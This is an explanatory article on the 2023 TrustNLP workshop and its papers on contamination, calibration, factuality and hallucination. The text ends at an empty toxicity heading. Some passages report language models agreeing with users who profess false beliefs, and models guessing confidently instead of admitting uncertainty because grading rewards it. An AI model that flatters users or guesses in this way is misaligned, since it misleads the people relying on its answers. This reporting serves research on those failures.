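# TrustNLP 2023: the Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, Toronto, July 2023

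## The workshop before ChatGPT and the day in Toronto

TrustNLP is a yearly research workshop on trustworthy natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with programs that read, write and translate human language. It collects work on the qualities people want from such programs besides accuracy: fairness to different groups of people, privacy of personal data, resistance to tampering, truthfulness, and answers that people can trace to their causes. The workshop first met in June 2021, and its third edition was in Toronto on 14 July 2023, the last day of the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. OpenAI had released ChatGPT seven and a half months earlier.

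A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-3 or ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that continues whatever text it is given. A prompt is the text a person gives it to get an answer. An earlier pretrained model is a smaller network of the generation of BERT, which Google released in 2018; researchers usually train such a model further to sort text into categories, and people don't converse with it. A hallucination is generated text that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on, and a factuality metric automatically scores how well generated text agrees with its source. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right; a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Data contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can inflate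 its score. Toxicity is abusive, hateful or demeaning content, whether a model generates it or is used to detect it. A trust dimension is one of the six headings the organisers used to sort the workshop's papers in a 2026 review: fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics and safety, truthfulness, and explainability.

### How a workshop at an ACL conference works

A workshop is a small meeting that a group of researchers runs at a large conference. To apply, the group submits a proposal of at most four pages. For 2023, ACL's *Joint Call for Workshop Proposals* covered three conferences and asked for a description of the topic, an estimate of the audience and a list of invited speakers, noting which had already agreed. The chairs judged proposals on originality, impact and the quality of the team. An accepted team does nearly everything itself, including recruiting reviewers (enough for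 three reviews of each paper, with nobody reading more than three papers), producing the proceedings and finding funding. The conference's only financial help is one free registration for an invited speaker.

Authors can submit a paper as archival, to appear in the printed proceedings, or as non-archival, to be presented only at the workshop. The non-archival track lets them show work that they have published, or hope to publish, somewhere more prominent. Dhamala (2021) set up the track for that reason in *CFP*, the call for papers for the first edition. The call also promised double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

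Ten people organised the 2023 edition. ACL's *The Third Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2023), the proceedings volume, lists seven of them under the Amazon division behind the Alexa voice assistant; two of the seven, Kai-Wei Chang and Aram Galstyan, also held university posts. The other three came from the University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Maryland and a company called Infinitus Systems. Amazon also sponsored the day, so one company had a large role in a workshop about whether people can rely on language technology. The reviewers were more mixed. Of the 29 people on the programme committee, 19 have a university affiliation and six have Amazon's.

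### Two introductions

The organisers wrote one-page introductions to the proceedings in 2021 and 2023, and the differences between them are a fair guide to what had changed. ACL's *TrustNLP* (2021) starts from consumer products such as virtual assistants, recommendation systems and tools for managing one's health. The organisers complain that researchers had long focused on improving accuracy, had only lately begun to add requirements of fairness and privacy, and had mostly studied each requirement alone. The introduction does not mention language models. The eight papers in the volume cover topics such as bias in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and explanations for programs that classify text.

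In 2023 the organisers turned to LLMs straight after the words of welcome. They wrote that LLMs had made language technology "omnipresent in various aspects of our everyday life", and added ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E to the voice assistants as examples. A worry about "safe and ethical use" replaced the earlier complaint about accuracy, and "safe" was added between "fair" and "privacy-preserving" in the list of things researchers want from a model. Factuality was also new. In 2021 the organisers had invited papers on models that were "explainable, fair, privacy-preserving, causal, and robust", without mentioning truth. That omission made some sense for the systems of the time, because a program that sorts film reviews into good and bad can be wrong but does not make statements about the world.

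The argument for holding the workshop did not change. Both texts object that researchers study these aims separately even though the aims can conflict, and both give the same example. Suppose a company wants to check whether its abuse filter is fair by comparing how often it deletes the posts of Black and white users. The company has to know which users are Black, and that is the sort of information a privacy rule tells it not to collect.

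The pairing of privacy and fairness is a good example, but it attracted little direct work. No paper on ACL's *TrustNLP* page has both words in its title. An audit of Twitter's abuse model by Kyra Yee and colleagues used keywords instead of demographic labels, although its abstract does not present this as a way of protecting privacy. A paper by Ioana Baldini and colleagues covered a different pair, bias and brittleness, and examined when a result that looks like bias is only due to a brittle model. Most of the other papers kept to one aim at a time, a habit criticized in both introductions.

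### Fifteen days in November

The organisers had to settle the workshop's topic, and draw up at least a provisional list of speakers, without knowing that ChatGPT was coming. ACL's conference website posted the call for workshop proposals on 20 October 2022, proposals were due on 15 November, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The dates therefore only partly support reading the 2023 introduction as a reaction to ChatGPT.

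Not much more than that follows. These people were already familiar with LLMs in November 2022. Sunipa Dev, who would give one of the Toronto talks, described them as in common use across the field in the abstract for a February 2022 seminar, *Towards Inclusive and Socially Aware Language Technologies* (Dev, 2022). The deadline also doesn't show when the introduction was written, because the organisers could revise it until the volume went to print. The chairs' decisions on proposals were due on 14 December, two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

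Authors, by contrast, had time to study ChatGPT. The timetable in ACL's call set the first invitation for papers for 10 January 2023 and the submission deadline for 24 April, nearly five months after ChatGPT's release. Some ran experiments on ChatGPT and wrote them up in that time. Projects begun in the summer or autumn of 2022, using the models available then, would have reached the reviewers at the same time, so the programme contained both kinds of work.

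### The programme

The organisers received 57 submissions and accepted 41 (72%), publishing 28 of them as archival papers. The conference page lists 44 papers, 16 of them non-archival, where the introduction implies 13. Neither text explains the difference. The extra three may be late additions from the main conference, as the page's entry for one non-archival paper still includes a note from its authors telling reviewers that the work was about to appear in another ACL volume.

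The workshop had grown quickly. ACL's *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2022) contains eight archival papers, the same number as in 2021, and the 2023 volume was more than three times as large. ChatGPT may explain some of the growth, but the workshop had also moved to the main ACL conference after two years alongside the conference of ACL's North American chapter. The 2024 edition, back with the North American chapter, printed 21 papers, which suggests that the host made some difference.

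The meeting was hybrid. About 30% of ACL 2023 registrants had chosen to attend the conference virtually, according to a page with the general chair's message on the website of Underline, which ran the conference's online platform. There is no separate figure for TrustNLP.

The day began at nine with ten minutes of opening remarks. Hal Daumé III and Ramprasaath R. Selvaraju spoke before the morning break and Rachel Rudinger after it, followed by 50 minutes of posters. Dev spoke after lunch. A panel discussion filled the rest of the early afternoon, and paper talks ran from 16:00 to 17:10, before a closing session with a best paper award. The four invited talks had 40 minutes each, or 160 in total, compared with 70 for all the spoken papers. All eight printed papers had a spoken slot in 2021, but in 2023 most authors must have presented only a poster.

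### The invited speakers

The content of the four speakers' talks in Toronto is hard to establish. The proceedings list their names and times without titles or abstracts, and the conference page omits the talks. TrustNLP's own website now presents the 2025 edition. Underline also hosts recordings, but none of the seven presentations on its page for Dev or the sixteen on its page for Rudinger is a TrustNLP talk. The proceedings and the conference page also omit the names of the panellists and the winner of the best paper award. The following account therefore covers what the speakers were working on around that time, which can only suggest why the organisers might have invited them.

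Rudinger, an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, studies commonsense reasoning and the social stereotypes that come with it. Her papers of 2022 and 2023 include *Nichelle and Nancy*, written with Haozhe An, whose subtitle names two possible sources of a model's bias about first names, the demographic group a name suggests and the number of pieces the model's software splits the name into before processing it. A name that is rare in the training text tends to be split into more pieces. If names common among Black Americans are rarer in that text, an experimenter who compares only Nichelle and Nancy cannot tell whether a model that treats them differently is responding to race, rarity or both. Four months after Toronto, Rudinger gave a talk at Maryland on this kind of difficulty, *On the Challenges of Measuring Gender Bias in Language Models* (Rudinger 2023). Its abstract starts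 with the question of why ChatGPT takes your brother for a doctor and your sister for a nurse.

Dev, a research scientist at Google, was also working on how to measure bias, with more attention to whose biases get measured. Her 2022 publications include a paper on rethinking fairness in NLP for India and another on measuring bias in models of Hindi. In 2023 came SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes from many parts of the world that her team built with the help of generative models, and MISGENDERED, a test of how well LLMs handle people's pronouns. *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, also from 2023, examines biases that come from the way researchers construct a bias test. Because of these, a low bias score may reflect the test more than the model, which is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as fair. Two of her co-authors that year, Chang and Anaelia Ovalle, were among the workshop's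 organisers.

Selvaraju's best-known work is Grad-CAM, a computer vision method published in 2017 that shows which parts of an image led a neural network to its answer. It takes the network's score for one answer, such as "business meeting", and calculates how strongly that score would respond to small changes in each pattern detected by a late layer of the network. It then adds up maps of where those patterns occur, giving more weight to patterns that affect the score more, and keeps only the regions that count in favour of the answer. The result is a heat map over the picture. Madhyastha (2023), a set of seminar slides, presents the method alongside explanations in words. In its example, a program answers that a man is about to lead a business meeting and gives as its reason that he is at the head of a table of men in suits. Such an explanation can sound right even if it played no part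 in how the program reached its answer. A heat map does come from the network's own calculation, though a person still has to interpret it. It is unknown whether Selvaraju spoke about any of this in Toronto, and the available record of the workshop doesn't show what he was publishing in 2022 and 2023.

Daumé is a professor at Maryland, where he leads a federally funded institute on trustworthy AI, and he also works at Microsoft Research. Eight weeks after the workshop, he gave a talk at his university, *Trust in the Absence of Verifiability*, whose abstract survives (Daumé, 2023). The abstract shows what he was arguing that September, but it does not mention Toronto, so he may or may not have made the same argument in July.

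Daumé argues that trust is irrelevant to false claims that people can easily check, and that the claims to worry about are the ones they can't. Suppose a Canadian reads in an LLM's output that the capital of Canada is Toronto. She knows that it isn't, so she won't believe the claim whether or not she trusts the model.

He then asks how far what an LLM "knows" (the quotation marks are his) complements what people know, and whether the LLM itself can supply the complementary information that a person lacks. The first question matters because a model is most useful where it has information that its user doesn't, and those are the claims the user is worst placed to check. The second suggests a possible way around this problem. A reader who cannot judge a claim about a medieval treaty could ask the model for evidence and judge that instead. But the evidence comes from the same source as the claim,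 and a model that has invented a treaty can also invent a chronicle that mentions it. Daumé's abstract promises partial answers, some good news and some bad, but doesn't give them. *Building Trustworthy AI Even When We Don't Understand It* (Daumé, 2024) repeats the argument the following summer in almost the same words.

The first step seems a little hasty. Trust matters even for claims that are easy to check, because such claims are harmless only if somebody checks them, and people who trust a model are the least likely to do so. Many readers will not look up a birth date, even though it takes seconds. Daumé could answer that this is a problem of habit, which a warning or a link might fix, whereas no change of habit will help a patient who cannot judge whether a summary of her scan is right. That seems correct, and it is the better reason for his distinction. The patient needs a substitute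 for the check she cannot make, such as a confidence figure that accurately tracks how often the model is right, or an automatic comparison of the summary with the radiologist's report.

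## Papers on evaluation: contaminated tests, prompt wording and confidence

A patient who cannot check a model's answer can rely on its confidence figure instead only if somebody has compared such figures with the model's results on questions with known answers. Three archival papers in Toronto examined ways this comparison can go wrong. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, its answers may change when the tester rewords the questions, and the usual source of its confidence figure may be a poor one. In *From Interpretability to Control*, a review of the workshop's six editions, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) read the three papers together as a move towards evaluation that accounts for wording and contamination.

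### Test questions in the training data

Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, argued that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether tests of ChatGPT were free of data contamination.

One of the two ways test data could reach ChatGPT was through the web, which holds many test sets and supplies much of the text that LLMs train on. OpenAI had not disclosed what ChatGPT trained on, so outsiders could not search the training data for a given test.

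Test questions can also reach the training data through users. According to the paper, OpenAI appears to have trained ChatGPT in three steps. Hired annotators first wrote good answers to prompts, and the model trained on those. Annotators then ranked several of the model's answers to further prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict their rankings. Finally, the model trained on more prompts while the second network scored its answers. Most of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's service, so a researcher who tests the model with a question may be adding that question to the training data for the next version.

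A leaked question does less harm without its answer, although earlier work cited in the paper found that even exposure to similar text can raise a score. Testers do not usually paste in the answers, but an annotator who ranks several answers to a leaked question will tend to put the right one first, so the answer could leak too.

The example was stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards some target. On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, Bowen Zhang and two colleagues posted a paper reporting that ChatGPT beat most earlier systems at this task without any special training. They tested it by submitting two public test sets of tweets to ChatGPT. OpenAI then updated the model several times. If the submitted tweets had leaked into its training data, later versions should do better on them.

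Aiyappa and colleagues put the same prompts to two later versions. They tested the 30 January 2023 version on 860 tweets from SemEval, a 2016 test set, entering them by hand at a limit of about 40 an hour. OpenAI had withdrawn that version by the time they decided to add the other set, the 2,157 tweets of P-Stance, so they tested only the 13 February version on both. The scores below are macro-F scores on SemEval, which average the F scores for "favor" and "against". An F score combines two rates. For "favor", these are the share of tweets marked "favor" that were in favour, and the share of tweets in favour that the model found.

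| Version of ChatGPT | Hillary Clinton | Feminist movement | Legalization of abortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 (Zhang's scores) | 78.0 | 72.6 | 59.3 | 70.0 |
| 30 January 2023 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 68.3 | 78.7 |
| 13 February 2023 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 71.9 |

The January version gained almost nine points. A leak could explain this, but the paper acknowledges that an improved model could explain it equally well. However, it adds that OpenAI's updates aimed mostly to curb bad behaviour and that some users found the model less impressive afterwards.

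The rest of the evidence makes a leak a less likely explanation for these scores. Two weeks later, most of the gain had gone. Zhang's team had also submitted the P-Stance tweets, on which the February version gained only 0.26 points. The testing conditions differed too. Aiyappa and colleagues gave the January version many tweets in one long chat, so earlier tweets could influence later answers, but they started a new chat for each tweet with the February version. They had no repeated runs from which to estimate chance variation. The baseline is also uncertain, because Zhang's paper used two names for what seemed to be the same score, and Aiyappa and colleagues had to guess which column to compare with theirs.

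The comparison also can't detect a leak that happened before the first version. SemEval's tweets were seven years old, and if ChatGPT had trained on them from the start, the scores in all three rows of the table would be too high.

The authors admit that the case study can neither prove nor disprove a leak, but their general argument doesn't depend on it. If a company keeps its training data secret and goes on training on users' prompts, outsiders cannot verify that a public test is clean, whatever the scores are. The weakness of this argument is that it applies equally to every public test of every such model, and doesn't show how far to mark a score down. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models do not always do better on the contaminated part of a test than on the clean part, which is a reason not to assume that contamination has raised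 a score. But researchers usually find the contaminated part by searching the training data for stretches of test text, which they can't do with a closed model.

Aiyappa and colleagues asked developers to document contamination, let outsiders inspect the training data for it, and avoid training on test data that users enter in prompts. They also described a precaution taken by the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, who put a unique string of characters in their files. Developers can filter out any document that contains the string, and a tester who finds that a model assigns it an oddly high probability has evidence that the model trained on those files. The filter works only if developers choose to use it, and testers need access to the model's probabilities to run the check.

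Two later papers that cite the Toronto paper continued both lines of research. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) examined contamination and poor testing practice in closed models, and *CoreEval* (2025) proposed automatically building contamination-resistant test sets from real-world knowledge. New questions prevent contamination from the web, since a model cannot have trained on a page that did not yet exist. They can still leak through users' prompts once somebody runs the test, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its owner's computers. The owner can promise not to train on them, but outsiders must again take the company's word for it.

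### One question in four wordings

Even if a test is uncontaminated, the score may depend on how the tester phrases the questions. Khatun and Brown (2023), in *Reliability Check*, measured this effect on text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3 that was OpenAI's best available model when they began.

They collected 1,268 statements in six categories from Wikipedia, research on conspiracy theories and GPT-3 itself, which supplied 592 of them. About half the statements had a known truth value. They put each statement to the model in four ways. The first added "Is this true?" and the second "Is this true in the real world?" The third asked for the view of "a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge". In the fourth, the user claimed to believe the statement and asked whether that was right.

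For each prompt, the researchers first restricted the model to a single word, yes or no, with the randomness switched off. They used the probability the model gave to its chosen word as its confidence, which cannot fall below 50% with two options. Then they let it answer the same prompt at length. The error rate in the table covers all four wordings, but only the statements with a known truth value. The last three columns give the share of statements for which the yes-or-no answer differed from the answer to "Is this true?"

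| Category | Statements | Error rate | Changed by "real world" | Changed by "scientific" | Changed by "I think" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 347 | 4.8% | 3.5% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Stereotype | 144 | 7.3% | 2.8% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Fact | 180 | 8% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| Fiction | 88 | 13% | 19.3% | 23.9% | 12.5% |
| Controversy | 389 | 24% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| Misconception | 120 | 26% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 15.8% |

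GPT-3 rejected most conspiracy theories and stereotypes, though it accepted some flattering stereotypes, such as that Asians are hardworking. It did much worse on misconceptions, which many people believe and repeat. It agreed under all four wordings that private browsing protects people from tracking by employers and governments. Khatun and Brown suggest that OpenAI had trained the model specifically to avoid conspiracy theories and stereotypes, while on misconceptions it had learned only from competing claims on the internet. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

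The paper reports that 6.2% of answers changed overall, but its own counts add up to 332 changes in 3,804 comparisons, or 8.7%. Some of the changes were correct. For example, the model agreed that Hobbits live in Middle Earth, then disagreed when the prompt mentioned the real world. Changes on the misconceptions can't be justified this way, because the facts, such as how private browsing works, don't depend on how the question is worded.

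Khatun and Brown found the model very agreeable when users professed a belief with "I think", and its long answers often told them that they were right or that the matter was subjective. In one-word answers, however, "I think" produced fewer errors than "Is this true?" on misconceptions (21 against 29) and conspiracy theories (6 against 12), but more on facts (19 against 7). Most of the facts were true and nearly all the misconceptions were false, so the pattern suggests that "I think" made the model more likely to answer no. The model's confidence in its yes answers was also lower with this wording.

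One-word answers may be a poor guide to what GPT-3 would tell a user. Asked whether Earth is the only known planet to support life, it answered no under every wording when limited to one word, but yes in three of its four long answers. It also had trouble with negatives. Given the statement that good luck charms don't work, it replied that no, it did not believe they work. A person understands this as agreement, but a program that reads only the first word counts it as an error. The error rates in the table therefore include some measurement errors, and the authors warn against fully automating such an analysis.

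By November 2026 models were far better at easy questions, but consistency was still a problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find simple, some with pictures, such as a request to count the mugs without steam. The prompts come in families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

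Much of that drop follows from arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will answer four questions in a row correctly about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). At 96% the figure is 85%, and at 98% it is 92%. The results are close to this, so they don't show that the best models are especially sensitive to small changes in a question. The lower figure still matters to a user who needs the right answer every time. Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, which suggests that the wording of plain text was no longer the main difficulty. They published only about a fifth of the prompts, which keeps the rest off the web.

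### Confidence from agreement

Khatun and Brown's figures also show that GPT-3's own probabilities were a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. In every category, at least 88% of its answers had a confidence above 97.5%. For misconceptions, 102 of the 392 answers that Khatun and Brown could check were wrong. Even if all the less confident answers were wrong, at least 13% of the highly confident ones must have been wrong too, compared with at most 2.5% for a well-calibrated model.

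*Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, DeLucia and Dredze, 2023) proposed estimating a model's confidence more accurately by rewording the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. A model is probably more confident in an answer if it gives the same one each time. The usual alternative, the answer's log probability, measures how likely the model was to write that text after one particular prompt, and it may be a poor guide to whether the text is true.

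The model answers the same multiple-choice question several times, each time from a separate prompt with different wording, and the agreement among its answers serves as the confidence. The method scores agreement in two ways. One is based on the majority vote, so if eight prompts out of ten lead to option B, the answer is B with a confidence of 80%. The other uses the Rand index, a statistic that in its general form measures agreement by comparing items two at a time. In the same example, 28 of the 45 possible pairs of prompts agree on B. If the last two prompts lead to two different options, no other pair agrees, and counting pairs in this way gives 62%.

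Portillo Wightman and colleagues tested the approach on ten multiple-choice datasets with GPT-3 and two models trained to follow instructions, T0 and FLAN-T5. They compared a single prompt written by people, several such prompts, and a set of paraphrases that a language model generated. More prompts allow finer distinctions, because the majority's share changes in steps of 20% with five prompts and 2% with fifty.

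To judge the results they used expected calibration error (ECE), the standard measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

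Here is an invented example. A model answers ten questions, each in five wordings, and gets seven right by majority vote.

| Wordings that agree | Confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13 points | 4 points |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points | 2 points |

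The ECE is 16 points. Suppose instead that the model, given a single prompt, gets the same seven answers right but reports 95% confidence every time. All ten answers then fall in one bin with 70% accuracy, so the ECE is 25 points. Using agreement to measure confidence gives a lower ECE in this example and also shows which answers are doubtful.

ECE alone doesn't measure that second advantage. A model that reported 70% for all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. The paper's code therefore also counts "swapped pairs", apparently cases where the model is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one.

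On the real datasets, Portillo Wightman and colleagues found that agreement across prompts gave better-calibrated confidence than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. However, using ten prompts takes about ten times as much computing time as using one.

The method fails when a model is consistently wrong. In the invented example, all five wordings of the fifth question in the top row lead to the same wrong answer, so the confidence is 100%. GPT-3's answers on private browsing are a real case. Agreement between five prompts is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent witnesses, because the same model answers every prompt and can repeat its mistake. If the model has learned a falsehood from its training text, neither rewording the question nor repeating it will remove the error. Repeating the question is a popular method, but according to MIT EECS's *A better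 method for identifying overconfident large language models*, it measures only the model's confidence in itself.

One remedy is to compare a model's answers with those of other models. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) trained a separate model to estimate confidence from the answers of several LLMs. In tests covering 12 LLMs and four styles of prompt, taking account of agreement between the LLMs improved calibration. Agreement between different models is better evidence than agreement between one model's answers to different prompts, but the models learn from much of the same web text and can share its misconceptions. In July 2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* was still auditing agreement both within a model and between models.

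A less demanding option is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared these statements with internal confidence signals in 30 models across ten tasks, and found that the two matched only weakly on individual questions. Models trained to follow instructions often remained overconfident, and prompts that suggested a confident attitude raised the stated figures without improving their match with the internal signals.

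Researchers have also begun to ask for more than a low calibration error. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a confidence estimate should stay the same when a prompt or answer is reworded without changing its meaning, and should change when the answer means something different. A patient who rephrased her question about the scan would then get the same confidence for the same answer. That confidence could still be too high, so the August 2026 study of stated confidence recommends calibrating it on held-out questions. If the model has already trained on those questions, it will look more accurate than it is, and the corrected confidence will still be too high.

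## Papers on false and harmful text: hallucination, toxicity and bias

One archival paper at the workshop used two factuality metrics to train models to write more accurate summaries. A patient who cannot judge a summary of her scan could also use such a metric to check it against the radiologist's report. Other papers looked for stylistic signs that a model's text was false, or measured how language models and content filters treat particular groups of people.

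### Training a model on a factuality metric

*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2023) deals with models that summarise news articles in their own words. Ordinary training makes a reference summary of each article more probable, but doesn't teach the model which of its own summaries are better or worse. Contrastive reward learning adds that information.

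For each article, a pretrained model first writes several different candidate summaries. A factuality metric scores them, which puts them in order from best to worst. Training then pushes the model to give better candidates a higher probability than worse ones, using this penalty:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + λᵢⱼ), for every j ranked below i

Here Sᵢ is the better summary of a pair and Sⱼ the worse one. The function f(S) is the model's log probability for a summary, adjusted for length, and λᵢⱼ is how many places apart the two summaries are in the ranking. Suppose the metric ranks summary A just above summary B, but the model scores A at −2.0 and B at −1.5. The penalty is −1.5 + 2.0 + 1 = 1.5. It falls to zero only when A's score is at least one point higher than B's. Chern and colleagues added this penalty to the ordinary training objective with a weight of 100, and used only 1,000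 articles from each of two datasets.

They tried two metrics, both quick enough to run many times during training. BARTScore uses a language model to calculate how probable the summary is, given the article. DAE splits each sentence into grammatical links between words, estimates whether the article supports each link, and scores the summary by its least supported link. For example, in "the mayor fired the police chief", the link between "mayor" and "fired" should score badly if the governor did the firing.

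For comparison, Chern and colleagues trained other models the same way, but with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. An expert annotator then rated summaries of 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 200 from XSum. CNN/Daily Mail summaries have several sentences and stay close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries are a single, more freely worded sentence. The annotator counted a summary as factual only if the article contained everything in it, and scored coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

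| Dataset | Metric used in training | ROUGE-1 | DAE | Factual | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE | 45.75 | 36.28 | 76% | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BARTScore | 41.07 | 88.92 | 99% | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DAE | 42.20 | 89.48 | 99% | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| XSum | ROUGE | 47.28 | 32.75 | 38% | 3.52 | 3.25 |
| XSum | BARTScore | 41.85 | 37.48 | 51% | 3.73 | 3.50 |
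| XSum | DAE | 44.38 | 40.91 | 50% | 3.62 | 3.29 |

The factuality metrics clearly did better than ROUGE, with little change in coherence or relevance. It is harder to tell how much they improved the original models, because the annotator didn't rate any summaries produced before this training. Some of the difference could be because training with ROUGE made the models worse. The 99% may also be partly due to copying, since a summary that repeats the article's sentences is sure to agree with it. On XSum, where the model has to rephrase more, about half the summaries still contained something unsupported.

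The method cannot detect errors in its metric, and Chern and colleagues used the same metric to decide when to stop training. The ROUGE models illustrate the risk, since they had the best ROUGE scores but also the most unsupported claims. Even a perfect factuality metric would only measure agreement with the source. If a radiologist's report names the wrong lung, a summary that repeats the mistake would still receive a perfect score.

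Companies train chat models in a similar way, but replace the factuality metric with a network that predicts human preferences. That network also makes errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so models can learn to sound more confident while becoming less accurate.

### Signs of a false answer

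A metric of this kind needs a source text, which most questions to a chatbot don't include. In *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023) tested whether style alone could identify a false answer. They put the questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to four sizes of GPT-3. They described each answer by 220 linguistic features, such as the number of adjectives per sentence, and trained a standard classifier only on these features to separate truthful answers from untruthful ones.

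The classifier correctly classified 75.6% of the largest model's answers. However, 642 of the 836 answers were untruthful, so labeling every answer untruthful would have been 76.8% accurate. For the smallest model, the classifier's accuracy and the share of untruthful answers were both 69.1%. In the largest model's answers, the feature most correlated with truthfulness was a measure of variety in adjectives, with a correlation of only 0.114.

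Lee and colleagues also tried a set of elementary science questions. A classifier trained on one set and tested on the other was right only 23.5% or 26.1% of the time, depending on which set it was trained on, which is much worse than tossing a coin. This would happen if most of the science answers were truthful and each classifier mostly repeated the more common label in its training data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier was often biased towards one label and that the small amount of data limits the findings. They still call the approach promising, which seems too optimistic.

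In the non-archival paper *Can NLP Models ‘Identify’, ‘Distinguish’, and ‘Justify’ Questions*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2023) wrote 200 questions that have no right answer and paired each with a similar question that has one. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future (“Who won the 2034 World Cup?”), and others assumed something false, left out information, were ambiguous or asked for something nobody can measure.

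GPT-3 correctly judged whether a question had a definite answer 67.6% of the time when shown one question at a time, compared with 79.2% for people and 50% for guessing. Its accuracy on questions about the future was only 53%. When it saw both questions of a pair and had to pick the answerable one, its accuracy rose to 92.5% on questions about the future but was 42%, below chance, on ambiguous questions. When the prompt stated that a question had no definite answer and asked why, GPT-3 gave a correct reason 88% of the time. It answered a question about the fourth world war by saying that there had been no such war.

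So GPT-3 probably contained the relevant knowledge in many cases but did not use it unless the prompt pointed to the problem. The 88% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Agarwal and colleagues asked for reasons only when the question really had no answer. A model that follows whatever the prompt assumes might also have produced reasons why an answerable question, such as "What is the capital of France?", had no answer.

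### Why models still guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the most developed explanation of this habit in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that some false statements result from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, even if that text contains no errors.

Their proof turns a text generator into a classifier. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. A tester can use the model to sort them, by accepting any statement whose probability under the model is above a certain threshold. If the model cannot sort the statements well, it must also generate false ones:

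generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small too after this stage of training. Sorting birthdays is hopeless unless the model has seen them often enough, since nothing about a name indicates the date. In the simplest case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Error rates therefore depend heavily on what people ask about, and will be higher for obscure people than for famous ones.

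A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because of the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than GPT-3, which had failed to recognise unanswerable questions in 2023, but it still guessed when told not to.

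In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala proposed giving a right answer one point, "I don't know" zero, and a wrong answer a negative score. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. This seems sensible, but a model can follow such a rule only if it can estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be right, and the calibration studies found that models are often overconfident.

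Hallucination was still "a significant issue" in November 2026, according to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). It names imitating plausible text as the most basic cause, followed by errors in the training data and training on human preferences, which can reward answers for being what people want to hear. The last cause is disputed. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on preferences reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of this training as still debated, and reports that researchers now propose training that directly penalises hallucination or rewards truthfulness. Chern and colleagues had the same idea for news summaries, and the newer methods, like theirs, depend on a reliable way to tell true answers from false ones.

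### Scoring models for hidden hostility

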